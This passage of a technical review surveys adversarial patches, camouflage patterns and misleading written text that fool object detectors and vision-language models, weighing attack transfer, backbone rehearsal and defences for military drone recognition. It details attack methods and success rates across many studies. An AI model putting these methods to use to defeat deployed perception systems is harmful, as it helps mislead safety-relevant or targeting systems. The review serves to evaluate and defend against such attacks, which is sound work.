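| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Grounding DINO, smaller | Open-vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
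| Grounding DINO, larger | Open-vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

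A model's type is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to patches. YOLO-World failed a third as often as the larger Grounding DINO, though both match image regions with text, and failure rates among the vision-language models ranged from 9.2 to 57.7 percent. A force that replaced its closed-set detector with a model that accepts text prompts could be better or worse protected, depending on the model it chose.

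Small differences between rates in the table mean little. If YOLO-World handled about 300 of the photographs with the grey square, its rate of 18.2 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, which is too wide to rank the model against Qwen3-VL-2B.

The detectors' failure rates also depend heavily on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Lowering the threshold for the larger Grounding DINO to 0.2 reduced its failure rate from 54.9 to 22.5 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced the rate to 3.6 percent. The patch evidently lowered the score of the correct box without removing it. At 0.1, YOLO-World failed more often than the larger Grounding DINO, at 11.1 percent, and YOLO11s still failed 67.2 percent of the time.

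Lowering the threshold seems to fix the problem without any drawback only because this test does not count false alarms. A detector passes if any of its boxes lands on the person, no matter how many others it draws.

### Missing boxes and wrong boxes

Liang and colleagues classify an error as omission when the model returns no box, substitution when it puts the box on the patch, and displacement when the box lands on neither the patch nor the person.

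Which of these happens depends largely on how the model produces its output. In a closed-set detector, a patch that pushes every score below the threshold leaves no box. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B start each box with a special marker and write no box without it. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text, whether or not they detect the person. A patch can only push their box off the person, which is harder, and this may be why they failed least often. The team tested only patches meant to suppress a detection, so the low failure rates of these three models may show that the attack suits them badly rather than that they are safe.

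A wrong box is harder for the rest of a system to detect because it has the same format as a correct one, and vision-language models of this kind usually give no confidence score that software could check. A box around the patch is also the wrong size. If a robot estimates distance from the height of the box, and the patch is a fifth as tall as the person, the robot will place the person at five times the true distance.

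Liang and colleagues consider omission the less dangerous failure because an empty output shows that something is wrong. That is true for a robot following a person it has already found, but not for a drone searching a road, because a working model also returns nothing when the road is empty. In a search, a misplaced box might even help by making an operator look at the picture. For a drone that steers itself into whatever the box contains, a misplaced box is clearly worse than a missing one. Each test photograph contained one person, so a misplaced box could not land on a bystander, as it could on a real street.

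The team also ran the eleven models on 999 street photographs from Waymo, a self-driving car company, without recomputing the patches. Some models failed more often and some less, and several failed in a different way. The next table, also in percentages, combines substitution and displacement as "wrong box".

| Model | No box, main test | Wrong box, main test | No box, street | Wrong box, street |
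|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.6 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Grounding DINO, smaller | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| Grounding DINO, larger | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |

Both sizes of Grounding DINO drew a wrong box in almost every failure on the street photographs. The counting rules may explain part of this. If a detector misses the person and also mistakes a signpost for someone, the rules count a displaced box, even though the patch did not move it. Busy streets have more objects to mistake for people. Even without a patch, InternVL3-2B found the person in only 27.6 percent of the street photographs, so its street figures are based on 305 pictures.

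### Limits of digital patches and full access

Liang and colleagues added the patches to the photographs by computer. They chose colours and textures that a printer could reproduce, but did not print the patches or photograph anyone wearing them. Their rates could therefore be higher than those in the field, where creases, shade and distance blur a pattern.

Distance matters most for drones. The earlier calculation gave 9 centimetres per pixel for a zoomed-in camera at 1 kilometre. At that distance, a patch 30 centimetres wide would cover about three pixels, too few to carry a pattern, but at 100 metres it would cover about 33. A wearable patch is therefore more likely to disturb a drone's final approach than its search. A pattern covering a whole truck could work from further away.

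The team also computed each patch with full access to the model it attacked, including all its weights, which is the worst case for the model. An opponent facing an unknown model would have to compute a patch on another model and hope that it transfers. The study did not test any patch on a model other than the one it was made for. Some of the photographs show people in shirts already printed with patches made against older detectors. All eleven models found at least 95 percent of those people before the team added its own patches, which suggests that transfer can fail. All the targets were people, so the results do not cover vehicles.

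### Rehearsing on a public backbone

If a force builds its detector on a public backbone, an opponent can download most of the same weights even if the detector itself is secret. The opponent can then test adversarial patches on those weights without the force noticing. A patch that works on the backbone might also work on every system built from it.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones. To test whether attacks transfer, they computed faint changes to pictures on one classifier and tried them on others from the same backbone, making about 20,000 comparisons. They also tried an attack that uses only the backbone and changes a picture until the backbone's vector for it no longer resembles the original picture's vector.

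The backbone-only attack did almost as well as an attack with full access to the finished classifier. It also did better than an attack with no access, but the comparison was uneven because that attack got only ten attempts per picture, and such methods normally need a thousand or more.

Attacks made on a stand-in model easily fooled classifiers in which only the last layers had been trained, but worked much less well when training had changed all the weights. A linear probe trains only a last layer, so a force that uses one is more exposed to these attacks.

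Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, give some reassurance about detectors. They attacked a detector that other researchers had fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP. An attack computed on the public CLIP weights lowered the detector's average precision from 24.0 to 20.3, while one computed on the detector's own weights lowered it to 0. Similarly, attacks computed on the detector hardly affected CLIP's ability to match pictures with captions, but attacks computed on CLIP destroyed it. The team's own method, which used both sets of weights, reduced the detector's average precision to 5.1 and CLIP's matching to almost nothing.

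Fine-tuning for detection apparently changed this model enough to weaken an attack prepared on the public model it came from. This only partly agrees with Arakelyan and colleagues, whose backbone-only attack stayed effective however the classifier had been trained. The difference may come from the task, because a detector has extra parts for placing boxes. Neither study used patches. Both slightly changed every pixel of an image, which an opponent can't do to the feed of another side's drone, so the results show how much weakness models share but not how well a printed pattern would work across them.

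Two other studies suggest that the risk goes beyond one task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that an attack on CLIP and similar models also disrupted captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that disrupt a backbone's vectors without targeting any one task, and measures the damage across several.

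Using a different backbone from everyone else could help. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines detectors of computer-generated images built on three public backbones with fixed weights. Attacks made on the CLIP or Swin version fooled the other about 56 percent of the time, but fooled the DINOv2 version only 8 to 10 percent of the time. Attacks made on DINOv2 fooled CLIP 31 percent of the time and Swin 28 percent. If a drone ran both a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model, reported whatever either one found, and the two failed independently, an attack rehearsed on Swin would fool both about 5 percent of the time (0.56 × 0.09). However, a small drone may lack the processor for two models, and running both would produce more false alarms.

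Secrecy also ends when the enemy recovers a drone and extracts the weights stored on board. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, full access to the model made the difference between 20.3 and 0. Encryption would delay the extraction. A force might limit the damage by fine-tuning separate versions for different units, but it would have to test each one.

### Patterns on vehicles

No experiment described here tests a computed vehicle pattern against an open-vocabulary detector. The nearest evidence comes from *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory. The team edited pictures so that vehicles blend into their surroundings, then tested them on models that had not been used to make them. These included multimodal language models, which were asked whether a vehicle was present.

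The scores below are for patterns made against one closed-set detector, Faster R-CNN. The detector columns give AP at the 0.5 overlap threshold, and the last column gives the share of correct answers.

| Pictures | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Multimodal language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the air, unedited | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.3% |
| From the air, edited | 32.3 | 19.3 | 10.7% |
| From the ground, unedited | 88.3 | 90.7 | 87.5% |
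| From the ground, edited | 30.2 | 39.0 | 31.8% |

These patterns transferred far better than the attack from CLIP to its fine-tuned detector, even though the models shared no known backbone. One reason may be that the edit changes the whole vehicle. By design, much of that change is ordinary camouflage, and a car that looks like grass from above is hard for any model to find. The transfer figures compare edited vehicles only with untouched ones, so they don't show how much of the drop came from blending alone. A control like the grey square would show this, using a vehicle blended into its surroundings without optimisation against a detector.

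Each edit was also made for a single picture, while a real truck carries one pattern past many backgrounds. To test the edits physically, the team projected edited images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but a laboratory projection is very different from paint on a moving truck.

Other vehicle studies leave the same gap. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns printed on 1:24 scale models of an Audi and tested on closed-set detectors such as YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and DETR. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) is written for defence use and covers camouflage for people. Its patterns look like ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage but still reduce detections across several modern detectors. Unlike the dazzle paint on Russian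 trucks, a uniform with these patterns would not stand out to a human observer.

### Removing the patch or training against it

*IPG* (2025) divides defences into three groups. Some find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Others train the detector on pictures that contain patches, a method called adversarial training. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against patches of limited size and number.

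*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on eleven closed-set detectors, using 94,000 pictures with 94 types of patch. The table shows average precision for people, at the 0.5 overlap threshold, for the undefended detectors and five of the defences. "Lowest" is the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | Average | Lowest | Added time per picture |
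|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 seconds |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 seconds |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 seconds |

The best defences more than doubled the score, and NutNet can process about 14 pictures a second on the team's hardware. None of the five defences requires retraining the detector. A force could in principle use one with an open-vocabulary model too, although the benchmark did not include any such models.

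NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best, even though it was only average at locating patches. In a test with printed patches at 3 to 9 metres, the attacks weakened with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on.

These gains shrink when the opponent knows about the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that patches computed against the defended system could substantially bypass the defences they tested. Patterned clothing is even harder to defend against, because blanking out a pattern that covers the whole body also removes the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that clothing computed against an undefended Faster R-CNN pushed average precision below 5.32 for most defences, while random patterns lowered it little. Adversarial training and one other method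 kept scores above 7, but when the researchers recomputed the pattern against each of these two, no defence kept a score above 6.74.

Retraining therefore helps, but the opponent can respond by recomputing the patch. Zheng and colleagues improved existing defences by an average of 15.09 points by training them on their more varied collection of patches. A similar cycle occurs with painted trucks, but patches are harder for the opponent to update. A painter can see from strike footage whether a new colour works, whereas recomputing a patch requires the new weights or a close substitute. If a force retrains privately, the opponent has to wait until it captures another drone.

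### Whether new words can repair the failure

Liang and colleagues tested rewording by keeping each vision-language model's patch fixed and changing only the request, for instance from "detect all people" to "detect all humans". The table gives cASR in percent.

| Model | Wording used to compute the patch | Three other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 39.2, 43.4, 57.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 28.0, 29.0, 45.9 |
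| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 17.1, 17.2, 17.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 1.3, 1.6, 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.7, 30.1, 42.7 |

Eleven of the 15 new wordings lowered the failure rate and four raised it. Rewording almost eliminated failures in LFM2.5-VL-3B but made them two to almost five times as common in MiniCPM-V 4.6, which had looked like the safest model. An operator could not have known whether a new wording would help or hurt without testing it on photographs of people wearing the enemy's patch.

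The team did not reword the prompts of the open-vocabulary detectors. The way those detectors work suggests that synonyms would help little. Suppose the patch shifts a region's vector from v to v + d. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, its score for the phrase t changes by d·t. A synonym has a slightly different vector, t + e, and its score changes by

d·(t + e) = d·t + d·e

Since e is short, the second term is usually small, so the synonym's score falls nearly as much as the original word's. In an invented example, a patch might lower a person's score from 0.33 to 0.19 for "person" and from 0.31 to 0.20 for "soldier", putting both below a threshold of 0.28. A quite different phrase, such as "square with a colourful pattern", might work better because it describes the patch itself. Searching for it would also flag posters and printed T-shirts, and would miss patterns that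 look like normal camouflage.

Showing a model example pictures may work better than giving it written instructions. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) describes a defence that keeps a library of known patches and attacked pictures. For each new picture, the software retrieves similar examples and shows them to a vision-language model, which judges whether a patch is present. With four examples, the method brought accuracy nearly back to its level on clean pictures, even when the patches were large, and it required no training. Somebody must still collect the patches, and the library gives no protection the first time an opponent uses a new kind of pattern.

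Giving a model new words or examples doesn't change the weights that the pattern exploits. If those weights belong to a public backbone, a lasting repair requires either training the backbone further to harden it or switching to another one. Most armed forces would depend on the company that made the original or on somebody else's release. The fake-image experiments suggest that switching from CLIP to DINOv2 might stop many attacks rehearsed against CLIP. But DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, so a model built on it alone can't compare a picture with a phrase, and the force would have to label examples again.

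## Written words that mislead models trained on text

Ordinary writing can mislead a model that learned from captions, whereas an opponent has to compute an adversarial patch. Such a model associates an object with the words written on it, and a label can outweigh the object's appearance. Researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness a typographic attack.

### The finding of 2021

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the weakness in CLIP two months after OpenAI announced the model. They were studying its neurons, the small units whose activity forms its internal description of a picture. According to OpenAI's summary, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and the team triggered it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.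 Photographs of handwriting often fooled the model too.

Training on captions probably explains why CLIP reads words in images. A photograph of a bakery may show the word "bakery" above the door and have the same word in its caption, so a model that links the two can match more photographs to their captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, although nobody had programmed it to.

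In terms of the cosine similarity described earlier, writing moves the picture's vector towards the vector of the written word, and a small move can be enough. In an example from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, a clock with the word "taxi" beside it came out as 87.6 percent taxi and 12.4 percent clock. CLIP computes such shares by multiplying each similarity by a scaling factor and exponentiating, so

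share of taxi / share of clock = e^(scale × (similarity to "taxi" − similarity to "clock"))

The ratio here is about 7. With a scale of 100, which OpenAI's CLIP uses, the two similarities would differ by only 0.02.

### How a word reaches the final comparison

The transformer versions of CLIP divide a picture into patches and add one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. After the last layer, it becomes the vector that the software compares with text. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much each patch contributes.

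In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong category names on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and trained two linear probes at each of these layers, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99 percent accuracy at the last layer of every model.

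To find the heads responsible, the team added text to 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

T = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

summed over the photographs. A few heads scored far above the rest, and in the ViT-B model these were all in the second half of the layers. The researchers then directed the attention of the selected heads away from the patches, and the written words had less effect. Directing more of it to the patches made the effect stronger. The intervention matters because a high score alone would show only that a head responds to text, without showing that it causes the error.

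The highest-scoring head also responded to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary photographs. Commercial vehicles often carry writing, so this weakness could cause errors even without a deliberate attack.

### Whether newer models are less affected

Some newer models are much less affected. Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated English word on a sticky note. As a control, they coloured over the word but left the note in place. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

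| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

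OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word about two times in three. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 models that, like CLIP, compare pictures with text. The ViT-B/16 design scored between 68.4 and 91.8 percent depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on. A model that is less sensitive to words may also be generally worse at recognising objects, so a force would have to check both before choosing a model.

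The last six rows list models that answer in words. Both LLaVA versions use the OpenAI image encoder from the first row, yet the larger version resists misleading text far better, so a larger language model can correct part of what the encoder gets wrong. Size doesn't help reliably, though, since Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0 percent, below the 4B version. The small vision-language models in the patch study are smaller than any of these.

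The latest commercial models still have this problem. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that written text substantially reduced the accuracy of several model families, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, at detecting AI-generated pictures. Meaningful text had more effect than random characters of the same length, so covering part of the picture can't explain the result. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, cites work showing that written text can also redirect models that follow instructions.

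### Text inside a detector's boxes

For military recognition, the most relevant test is on RegionCLIP, an open-vocabulary detector whose image encoder was fine-tuned from CLIP's. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) digitally added text inside the bounding box of each object in the COCO and LVIS test images. They tested the detector first with the correct boxes, so that it only had to name the contents, and then with boxes proposed by a separate network, as a detector in use would work.

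The last column shows the score with their defence, a learned vector that the software inserts before each category name. The COCO scores are AP at the 0.5 overlap threshold, and the LVIS scores are mean AP.

| Test | No text | Text in each box | Text, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, correct boxes given | 65.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| COCO, proposed boxes | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| LVIS, correct boxes given | 50.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
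| LVIS, proposed boxes | 11.1 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

On COCO the text cut the score by more than 60 percent, both with given boxes and with proposed ones, so fine-tuning for detection did not fix the weakness. The defence recovered about 40 percent of that loss with given boxes but only 18 percent with proposed boxes, the more realistic setting.

The test probably overstates the danger in some respects. Every object carried text, and the scores include no control with blank labels, so some of the loss may come from the labels covering the objects. In the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, words added by computer usually reduced the accuracy of CLIP-type models more than real handwriting did. One ViT-B/32 model was 56.2 percent accurate with computer-added words and 74.7 percent accurate with handwritten ones.

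The effect of misleading writing also depends on the detector's list of phrases. For example, writing on a truck might lower its similarity to "truck" from 0.33 to 0.29 and raise its similarity to another name on the list to 0.31 (invented numbers). A detector that must choose one name per object will mislabel the truck, but one searching only for "truck" with a threshold of 0.28 will still report it. Short lists may therefore protect against some typographic attacks as well as reduce confusion between names, though a stronger shift would still push the truck below the threshold.

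RegionCLIP's result may not apply to every open-vocabulary detector. YOLO-World uses CLIP's text encoder, but its image encoder did not go through CLIP's training on captioned pictures. OWLv2 started from an image encoder that learned from captions, so it is more likely to be misled by written words. These are inferences from the designs, and confirming them would require testing each detector.

### A robot that picks up the wrong object

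*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies what happens when a machine acts on such an error. Its simulated household robot is given the name of an object, finds it, picks it up and carries it to another place. The detector Detic outlines the objects in view. CLIP then compares a crop of each one with the requested name, and an object counts as the target if the similarity is at least about 0.28.

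The researchers added CLIP to the robot themselves. They say the original robot, which uses Detic alone, is not vulnerable because Detic doesn't compare images and text in a shared space. That reason is doubtful, since Detic can match image regions with vectors from CLIP's text encoder. Their conclusion may still be right, because the part of Detic that processes images learned mostly from labelled pictures, but they did not test it.

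Iranmanesh and Liu tested a robot on 1,199 simulated tasks. Without interference, it completed 10 and failed another 49 only at the final step of putting the object down. The researchers added a printed label to the scene in each of these 59 tasks, so that they could attribute any new error to the label. The robot then picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8 percent. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the ten tasks it had completed without the label.

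In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the robot behaved as it had without the label. The researchers attribute these failures to the viewing angle, objects in the way, and how much of the label appeared in the crop. They had placed the labels where the robot could easily see them, so less visible labels might succeed less often. With 59 tasks, the margin of error for predicting similar cases is about 12 points either way.

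Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because the labels scored in the same range as the real targets, between 0.28 and 0.30. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. The robot also stored its conclusion in a map, and it sometimes moved away for several seconds and then returned to the wrong object without checking it again.

Iranmanesh and Liu suggest three remedies but did not test them: confirming an object from several angles before storing it, treating image crops that contain writing as untrustworthy, and checking again just before the robot grasps the object. None of them changes the image encoder. The last would suit a drone that locks onto a target and then approaches it, although seeing the same writing again could cause the same mistake.

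### Switching off the heads that carry text

Azuma and Matsui's defence trains one word vector on labelled pictures, with and without misleading text, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The same vector works in RegionCLIP without further training. On RegionCLIP's ordinary test pictures, it changed the scores by at most 0.3 points.

Dyslexify requires no training. It ranks the attention heads by the score T and switches off their contributions to the class token one by one, keeping only the changes that help. It stops before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures falls by a full point. This switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. On three collections of photographs with real written labels, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model and the collection. On other tasks, the loss of accuracy varied. The closest of these to military recognition was naming aircraft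 types, where Dyslexify lowered the ViT-L model's accuracy from 36.4 to 34.6 percent and Azuma and Matsui's method lowered it to 32.9.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads in CLIP that respond to written words. They train a helper model on unlabelled images to break each head's output into features, then check how much the pictures that activate each feature resemble one another. A feature for cats is activated by pictures of cats, while a feature for a written word is activated by unrelated pictures that contain similar text. They suppress the heads dominated by features for written words.

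The simple version suppresses those heads on every picture. An adaptive version first measures how strongly a head responds and suppresses it only if

(response − usual response) / usual spread > θ

where the usual values come from pictures without text, and the researchers choose θ with a set of attacked pictures. The table averages accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. The middle column also averages the three photograph collections.

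| Defence | Misleading words | Ordinary pictures | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 81.5% | None |
| Defense-Prefix | 66.4% | 81.4% | Train one word vector |
| Dyslexify | 66.9% | 81.3% | Choose heads with labelled pictures |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 74.4% | 80.5% | Train a helper model |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 71.0% | 81.4% | Train a helper model and choose θ |

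The adaptive version gives up some protection but barely reduces performance on ordinary pictures. Some losses are larger than the average. On the biggest CLIP model, the worst loss was 2.9 points with suppression always on, and the adaptive version cut it to 0.4.

These methods suppress writing in general without retraining the image encoder, so an opponent who changes the word doesn't force another update. This is an advantage over retraining for each new paint scheme. A force would have to repeat the preparation only when it changed its backbone, and the preparation can be quick. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) needs 1,280 pictures and less than a minute of computing per CLIP model.

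The advantage is less certain for detectors. Hufe and colleagues warn that Dyslexify protects only the class token, while written information remains in the patch vectors. Protecting the class token is enough for a system like the household robot's, which classifies one crop at a time. A detector such as OWLv2 matches individual patches with text, so it may need a different defence. A force that suppresses writing also loses information it may want, such as a vehicle's registration number.

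### Closed-set detectors and painted letters

A conventional closed-set detector has no text encoder, and its training does not reward linking a written word to its meaning. OpenAI believed in 2021 that earlier vision systems did not share CLIP's weakness to written words. But if most of the Russian trucks in a detector's training pictures carry a painted "Z", it may learn to rely on the letter's shape. It may then miss trucks without the letter and mistake other vehicles that carry it for military ones. Training on pictures of trucks without the letter could correct the error, and the detector would not respond to words absent from its training data in the way CLIP does.

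A model that takes no text prompts may still have learned to recognize written words in images during pretraining. The 2021 study found that typographic attacks also worked on linear probes, which have fixed categories. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model adapted to diagnose skin lesions and found that written words reduced its accuracy by up to 22 points. An army that trains a small classifier on top of CLIP, as TNO did, could therefore inherit the weakness.

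### Writing seen from the air

The detection and robot tests did not use military vehicles or long-range drone images. At 9 centimetres per pixel, the resolution calculated earlier for a zoomed-in camera at 1 kilometre, a half-metre letter would be less than six pixels tall. Motion, haze and video compression would blur it further. Writing, like a wearable patch, may therefore matter more in a drone's final approach than in its search, but nobody has published the distance at which writing starts to mislead a model.

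Iranmanesh and Liu mention a related study, CHAI, which used misleading signs to attack large vision-language models that guide drones and ground vehicles. CHAI reported attack success rates of up to 95.5 percent in aerial object tracking. The signs were optimised for the attack, and the systems had to follow objects or make navigation decisions, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary detector would misname a truck.

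Measuring this for a particular detector would be fairly simple. A team could film the same vehicles from several heights, with writing on them, with blank panels of the same size, and with neither. The team would also need to repeat the flights with writing in the languages found on local vehicles, because the photographs in SCAM contain only English words.
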